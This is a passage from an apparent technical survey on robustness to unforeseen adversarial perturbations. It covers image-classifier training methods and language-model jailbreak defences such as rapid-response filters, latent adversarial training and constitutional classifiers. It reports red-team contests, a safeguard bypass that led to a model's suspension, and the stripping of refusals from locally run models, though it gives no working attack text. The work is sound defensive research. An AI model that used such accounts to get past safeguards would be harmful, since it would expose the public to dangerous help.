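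A made-up example shows how two types can conflict. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features. Each averages 0.04 when the label is +1 and −0.04 when it is −1, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

- **ℓ∞ attacker:** can change every feature by 0.08. This reverses the averages of all the weak features but cannot flip the strong one.
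- **ℓ1 attacker:** can make changes that add up to 2. This can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 400 in size.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time against the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that uses the sum of the weak features is almost always right against the ℓ1 attacker. But no classifier does well against an attacker who can use either method. An ℓ1 attack can give any input labelled +1 a strong feature of −1. An ℓ∞ attack can make the weak features of an input labelled −1 look like those of the +1 class, and 90% of these inputs already have a strong feature of −1. The altered inputs from the two classes then look the same but need different labels, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 45%.

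Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, looked for a better compromise. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), trains the network against an attack that, at each step, tries one move suited to each norm and keeps the one that most increases the network's loss. The alternatives are to run a separate attack for each norm and train on either the worst result or all of them.

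The CIFAR-10 results come from *robust union*, the code release by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020). An image counts in the last column only if the network withstands all three attacks on it.

| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 0.03 (%) | ℓ2, 0.5 (%) | ℓ1, 12 (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
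| Worst of three attacks | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.7 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 53.4 | 46.1 |

Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, MSD loses about three points against ℓ∞ attacks and gains 37 against ℓ1 attacks. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the small differences may be due to chance. Training on ℓ1 alone failed even against ℓ1 attacks, probably because the network learned to resist attacks found by the search used in training, and the tests used a different search.

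Some papers define combined accuracy less strictly. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. By that definition, the ℓ2-trained network above would score 45%, although its accuracy is at most 28.3% against an attacker who can choose between the two norms.

### What happens to the attacks left out?

Training on more attacks can reduce robustness to an attack left out of training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) first trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks. They then continued training on the stronger of ℓ2 and StAdv, which warps an image by shifting its pixels. Accuracy against StAdv rose from 2.1% to 58.7%. Accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used at either stage, fell from 28.4% to 12.5%. Accuracy against ReColor, which changes an image's colours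 and was also left out of training, rose from 44.9% to 49.0%.

A more flexible method uses a second network to generate the training perturbations. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) trains this generator to find noise that makes the classifier robust to several norms. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 51.1% for it on CIFAR-10. They compare this with 21.4% for the best norm-trained network, but elsewhere list 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained network of the same design, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

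Training on many attacks also takes a lot of computing time. Dai and colleagues trained networks from scratch against ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor. Running all four attacks on every image and training on the worst took 61 hours and gave 37.4% accuracy against the worst attack on each image. Picking one attack at random for each batch of images, a shortcut from the noise-generator paper, took 13 hours and gave 30.8%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still describes the computation needed to cover many attacks as an obstacle, along with the trade-off between types of robustness.

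### A bound on the loss from an unseen attack

Dai and Mahloujifar's bound limits how much worse a network can do against the target threat model T than against the source threat model S used in training. By definition, S(x) is a strict subset of T(x) for every input x. A new attack that does not contain the old one still fits this definition if T is the union of the two.

The network f consists of a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier g. Its variation under a threat model N is

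$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert_2\,\right].$$

Let L_S(f) and L_T(f) be the average losses under the worst perturbations in S and T. Suppose that a change of size 1 in the features changes the output of g by at most σ, and that a change of size 1 in this output changes the loss by at most ρ. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T).$$

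The proof compares the worst perturbation of x in T(x) with the worst in S(x). Both belong to T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition of V(h, T). Their losses differ by at most ρσ times that distance, and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

The bound can be too loose to limit the error rate. If the features are the network's final scores for each class and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then σ = 1 and ρ = √2. With a source loss of 0.3 and a target variation of 0.5, the target loss is at most about 1.01. A wrong label implies a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that image, so the network could misclassify every image and still have an average loss of 1.01. At the same source loss, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 50% only if the target variation is 0.033 or less. Dai and Mahloujifar acknowledge that their bounds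 can be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss from an unseen attack.

### What must be true of the unseen attack?

The learner cannot calculate V(h, T) because it does not know T. Dai and Mahloujifar therefore assume an expansion function s, which converts variation under S into a limit on variation under T. It must be increasing, tend to zero as its argument does, and satisfy s(v) ≥ v and

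$$V(h, T) \le s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor in the class. If such a function exists, the increase in loss is at most ρσ·s(V(h, S)). The learner can then lower this limit by reducing V(h, S), even without knowing s.

Sometimes no expansion function exists. If S allows no changes, every network has zero variation under S but may have a large variation under T. The same can happen when S is large. Suppose the attacker in training can change only the left half of a picture, while the real attacker can change either half. A network whose features ignore the left half has zero variation under S, even if it is very sensitive to changes in the right half.

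Dai and Mahloujifar prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors when S is a norm ball and T adds a ball in another norm. They assume that the extractor's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction is at most a fixed multiple of that in its least sensitive direction. For example, CIFAR-10 images contain 3,072 numbers, so if S is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and T adds ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the variation under T is, by direct calculation, at most about 3.5 times that under S.

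The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Dai and Mahloujifar measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks, for several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models. For each pair, all the points lay below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This supports the assumption for networks like those, but the definition requires the inequality to hold for every network in the class. The measurements also did not include attacks such as Snow or Kaleidoscope, so they provide no evidence about those attacks.

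The bound is therefore useful only if the unseen attack moves the features by an amount that is predictable from the source perturbations. It also assumes that the unseen attack does not change the correct label, since both losses use the original y.

### Training for low variation

The bound suggests adding the variation on the training examples to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_{f = g \circ h}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'')\rVert_2\right].$$

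The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. PGD finds the two perturbations in the second term by pushing their features apart.

The table shows results for one network design, ResNet-18. The training attacks are ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 or ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The final column gives accuracy against an attacker who can also use StAdv, ReColor, and larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes.

| Data set and training attack | Penalty λ | Clean (%) | Training attack (%) | All attacks (%) |
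|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0 | 54.9 | 22.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 49.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNette consists of ten of ImageNet's classes. The penalty improves accuracy against the combined attacks in every row, but on CIFAR-10 it stays below 13%. Clean accuracy also falls, by ten points for the ℓ∞-trained network on CIFAR-10. Dai and Mahloujifar suggest that the penalty forces the decision boundary to be smooth, which may prevent the network from fitting some images.

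### Replacing the unknown set with perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to approximate the set of pictures that look the same to people. Their distance, LPIPS, compares two pictures by how strongly they activate the internal layers of an image network such as AlexNet. If φ(x) is the list of those activations, suitably normalised, the perturbation set is

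$$U_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches this set for the picture that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains on it. The set can include pictures with slight warping, recolouring or pixel noise, so the developer doesn't need a separate attack for each type of change.

Dai and Mahloujifar compared PAT with and without their variation penalty on CIFAR-10. The "four attacks" column gives accuracy against the worst of ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor. The final column gives accuracy against an attack that searches the LPIPS set with radius 0.5.

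| LPIPS radius in training | Penalty λ | Clean (%) | StAdv (%) | Four attacks (%) | LPIPS attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

PAT with radius 1 reaches 27.8% against four attacks not used in its training. But Dai and Mahloujifar point out that the LPIPS set contains a large part of those attacks, so in their terms many of them were foreseen.

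PAT also fails against perceptual attacks. The network trained at radius 1 correctly classifies only 9.8% of images under the LPIPS attack, even though the attack uses half that radius. The search used in training evidently misses many successful perturbations. The penalty triples this accuracy, but the attack still succeeds on more than two-thirds of images.

Another limitation is that the distance is measured with AlexNet, a neural network, so it may be small between pictures that look clearly different to people, or large between pictures that look the same. The developer must also choose a radius without knowing the attacker's. In the table, doubling the developer's radius raises accuracy against the four attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 15 points if there is no penalty.

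On 100 ImageNet classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding the variation penalty raised PAT's score to 29.5%.

### Learning the perturbation set from examples

Sometimes a developer has examples of the perturbations but no formula for them. A camera might have photographed the same rooms under different lighting, for instance. Wong and Kolter, in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), train a generative model on such pairs of original and altered pictures. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

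1. An encoder receives an original picture x and its altered version, and compresses the difference between them into a short list of numbers z, the code.
2. A decoder receives x and z and tries to reproduce the altered picture.
3. Training rewards accurate reproduction. It also keeps the codes close to a distribution that the model can predict from x alone, so that nearby codes produce plausible alterations.
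4. After training, the perturbation set for x contains every picture that the decoder produces from x and a code within some radius of the centre of that distribution. The developer uses held-out pairs to choose the radius.

Adversarial training then searches over codes instead of pixels. The developer can also apply randomized smoothing to the codes and certify that the label stays the same throughout part of the learned set.

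The learned set covers only the kinds of change that occur in the training pairs. A model trained on changes in lighting is unlikely to produce stickers or snow. Its decoder may also blur details, so real altered pictures may lie slightly outside the set.

Held-out pairs measure how well the perturbation set covers typical changes, but an adversary can look for unusual ones. If the set covers all of 1,000 fresh pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of the alterations in the data. A robust classifier will then rarely meet an alteration it was not trained for if lighting varies by chance, but an attacker who controls the lamps can pick a missing alteration every time.

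### Updating the network as attacks appear

Developers can also retrain a deployed network when someone publishes a new attack. Dai and colleagues (2025) formally define the goal as keeping the loss under the worst known attack on each image below a set limit, with a higher limit during a grace period after a new attack appears. A defence must therefore resist new attacks to some extent, adapt to them quickly and stay robust to old ones.

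Their method, regularized continual robust training, adds a penalty both to the original training and to every update. The penalty measures how far a known attack can move the network's final scores from their values on the unaltered image:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

Here h(x) is the list of scores and C(x) is the perturbation set of the attack in use. If C(x) contains x, the variation penalty on the same scores is at least this large and at most twice as large, by the triangle inequality.

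Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most proportional to the sum of the average amounts by which each moves the classifier's scores, plus a term for sampling error. Neither attack has to include the other. But when one attack is unknown, the learner can measure and reduce only the other's effect on the scores, so the theorem again needs an assumption that links the two. It also requires a loss that is bounded and changes gradually with the scores, which rules out cross-entropy because it is unbounded and the error rate because it jumps when the predicted label changes.

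The experiment below starts with a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Each later update adds one attack and samples each batch's attack from those known so far, favoring the ones that currently cause a high loss. The final column gives accuracy against the worst of all four attacks, including those the network has not yet been trained on.

| Newest attack in training | Penalty | ℓ2 (%) | StAdv (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ReColor (%) | Worst of four (%) |
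|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | No | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | Yes | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| StAdv | No | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 13.8 |
| StAdv | Yes | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| ℓ∞ | No | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 28.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Yes | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
| ReColor | No | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| ReColor | Yes | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

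With the penalty, the network scores 31.3% against the four attacks when it has been trained on only one of them. Three updates raise that score by less than four points. The StAdv update temporarily halves the score, because accuracy against ℓ∞ falls from 34.0% to 15.4%. An attacker who discovers ℓ∞ attacks at that point faces a weaker network than the original.

The network loses robustness to old attacks much faster if each update uses only the newest attack. In that setting, the ℓ∞ update lowers accuracy against StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

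The initial training and three updates together took 27 hours, compared with 61 hours for training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks. Training from scratch reached 37.4%, about 2.5 points more, and also did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best.

Accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. In a separate test that also began with ℓ2 training, half the penalty gave an accuracy of only 17.4% against StAdv. A developer who has never seen StAdv cannot use it to choose the strength.

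The penalty can use random noise instead of an attack, which takes less computation. In another test, Dai and colleagues trained a network on ℓ∞ attacks with a penalty for score changes under uniform noise, and evaluated it on twelve attacks. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy from 48.7% to 51.6% and accuracy against the worst attack on each image from 1.3% to 8.4%, but lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 51.0% to 40.6%. In later updates on ImageNette, the noise penalty often lowered the combined accuracy against the old and new attacks, while the penalty based on attacks generally raised it.

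### How the methods relate to the theory

Most of the positive results for unknown perturbations assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that some classifier in the class being learned makes no errors under any permitted attack. None of these networks comes close to that. Such a network may still exist, since training may have failed to find it, but one of the theorems' main conditions has not been shown to hold. Adversarial training also only approximates robust ERM, because neither its attacks nor its search over network weights is exact.

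The methods also lack assumptions specific to the form of access that each one resembles:

| Method | Closest form of access in the theory | What the theorem assumes and the method lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on one attack | An imperfect attacker | The same attack program at test time, and an online learner with a known limit on its mistakes |
| Training on several attacks | A known family of candidate sets | The true set is in the family; for unions of ordered families, an attack oracle or permission to abstain |
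| Variation penalty | Perturbations of the training points, from a smaller set than the attacker's | An expansion function that covers the unseen attack |
| Perceptual training | An ordered family of balls with unknown radius | The true set is one of the balls, and the learner can find the largest radius that some predictor withstands |
| Sets learned from pairs | Perturbations of the training points | The whole of U(x) for each training point, not just a few members |
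| Continual training | Successful attacks that arrive over time | A limit on the total number of successful attacks, which requires that updates do not undo earlier learning |

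## How do language-model defences fare against new kinds of jailbreak?

Language-model defences now block most of the attacks that their developers left out of training, but persistent attackers still find ways past them. In *Explained*, Kumari describes a jailbreak as an attempt to make a model ignore its developers' safety rules. In the theory's terms, x is a harmful request, the correct response is to refuse, and U(x) contains every other way of asking for the same help. This set includes translations, paraphrases and whole conversations, so nobody can list its members. No norm ball resembles it, because changing one word can make a dangerous question harmless, and two requests with no words in common can be for the same thing.

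In practice, the wording of a request greatly affects whether a model helps. In 2026 Tech against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), all but two of the models gave some useful help. One way of framing the requests got a usable response just under 2% of the time, and another got one 16.9% of the time.

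### Repairing the filter after each break

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of release. They propose to repair a defence quickly instead of trying to make it perfect in advance. Their defence is a filter, a small language model that reads each request and blocks suspected jailbreaks. The repair has three steps:

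1. The developer collects one successful example of the new attack.
2. Another language model makes 1,000 attempts to imitate it, aimed at various harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the filter on the imitations and on harmless requests, then sets its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate where it was.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three models with six types of attack. After one example of each type, the success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same type and 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Using the imitations lowered the average success rate over both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the filter had trained on requests from the same collection as those in the test.

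The 93.6% figure applies to new versions of the six known attack types, not to a seventh type. A persistent attacker could also still succeed. If a version used to work half the time, it would now work about 3% of the time, so an attacker would need about 31 independent attempts on average instead of two.

This method resembles the online model that counts successful attacks, but the limit of lit successes has no practical use here. The filter has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so the general bound on lit is 128 billion, and nobody has shown that retraining the filter keeps the number of successful attacks within even that bound. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it. They warn that quick repairs may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm.

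Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a repair in 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. As of 12 June, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model.

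The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests. Like the 99.6% in the earlier experiment, that figure measures protection against an attack the developer already knows. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The online learning model allows an update before the next attack, but this update took nearly three weeks, during which no customer could use Fable 5.

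### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training needs no example of the attack. It perturbs a network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute from the input. Let f be the layers up to some point and g the remaining ones. Training then solves

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

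Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that activations represent the content of an input more compactly than the input itself. A small change to the activations may therefore trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which text would trigger it.

The perturbation set is again a norm ball, but around the model's activations. Some points in the ball correspond to no possible input, and an unknown jailbreak may push the activations outside it. The method therefore assumes that resistance inside the ball carries over to attacks outside it, an assumption similar to Dai and Mahloujifar's expansion function.

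Casper and colleagues applied latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal representations during training, to a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. They tested it on deceptive texts written by people. The gain on a combined measure of ordinary and robust performance was only about 1% larger than the gain from perturbing the representations of individual words, though the advantage was much greater for images. In some configurations, latent adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in it earlier.

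Later work got better results by choosing perturbations that push the model towards a specific harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this to Llama-3-8B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, and also perturbed the word representations. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one given ordinary refusal training.

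| Training | Success rate of the best of six attacks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Score on a general knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 100.0 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 6.8 | 99.8 | 61.3 |

An attacker who picked the best of the six attacks for each request could succeed more often than the second column suggests, but the automated grader also sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of one attack from 8.9% to 14.3%, much as training an image classifier on one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Refusal training with the perturbations lowered the rate to 3.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks for the final model by hand.

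### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from written lists of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and answers on these topics, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to read requests and another to read the protected model's answer as it appears and stop it partway if necessary. Checking the answer helps when the perturbation set U is unknown, because an unfamiliar way of asking can still lead to a recognisable kind of answer.

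To test the classifiers on new attacks, Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and text changes they had not used to expand the training data. The model blocked over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

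This test resembles a change of attacker after training, except that the developer chose the new attacks. It may also slightly overstate the classifiers' performance, because Sharma and colleagues set the blocking thresholds using the collection of attempts from which they drew the held-out ones. 5% of 5,681 is about 280 attempts, which a real attacker could reuse.

The same researchers also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. The participants knew how the system worked and could adapt to it. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. They were trying to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and the participants never attacked the later version, which refused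 much less often.

The contest also used a weaker standard than robust risk. At least four reports succeeded on even the hardest question, so somebody found an attack that worked for each of the ten questions. Under robust risk, all ten count as failures. The contest instead measured how many questions a single jailbreak could answer, which corresponds to a weaker attacker who must choose one transformation for every input. By that standard, the best reports succeeded on seven to nine questions, or on at most five if the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues defend the weaker standard by arguing that a non-expert would need reliable answers to most of the questions in a long technical process.

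### Attackers who adapt

Further testing at Anthropic revealed two classes of attack that could evade these classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the request. They then reduced the compute required by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production version, the small classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations.

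Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak is one that got answers to all eight. The refusal rates are for ordinary traffic and include any refusals that were deserved.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Refusal rate (%) | Relative computing cost |
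|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the production version were exactly as vulnerable per query as the system in the first row, and breaks occurred independently, there would still be about a 15% chance that it accounted for at most one of the 14 breaks in their two rows. The contests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

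Experts working outside the paid contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, so the zeros do not prove that such jailbreaks are absent. UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.

Successful attacks can make the model's answers worse, a drawback for the attacker that robust risk does not measure. One attack on the earlier design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that harm the answers less.

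The limit on the number of lit successful attacks is too high to be useful even for a linear probe, which has far fewer weights than a whole network. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, the model Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, has about 188,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the limit is about 3 million.

### Who decides what counts as harmful?

The theory assumes that every attack comes with a correct label, but people disagree about which answers a model should refuse. In the 2025 contest, many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading. The answers contained enough of the expected details to score well, but Sharma and colleagues believe that many were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

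The Amazon report caused a similar disagreement. The US government treated the bypass as a matter of national security, while Anthropic described it as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. If Anthropic was right, the repair trained the new classifier to block requests that did little harm.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets zero to three points for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale measures capability gain against tools already available, so a jailbreak's rating can change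 as models improve. The online model, by contrast, requires that some fixed predictor can match the labels in every round.

Written rules at least let developers change the labels without waiting for new attacks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when Fable 5 came out, its filter reacted even to the question "What is protein?" Anthropic had started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model sooner. It later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. But a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as Anthropic refined its classifiers against new threats.

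Some requests have no single correct label even when the rules are clear. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a pathogen, and a filter that sees only the text must treat them alike. As in the two-input problem with overlapping perturbations, no predictor can withstand every attack in this case. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by checking who is asking. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5, only to vetted US organisations.

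Such checks and filters work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who runs a copy on their own computer can leave out the filter and remove the model's trained refusals. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models altered in this way, and all failed.
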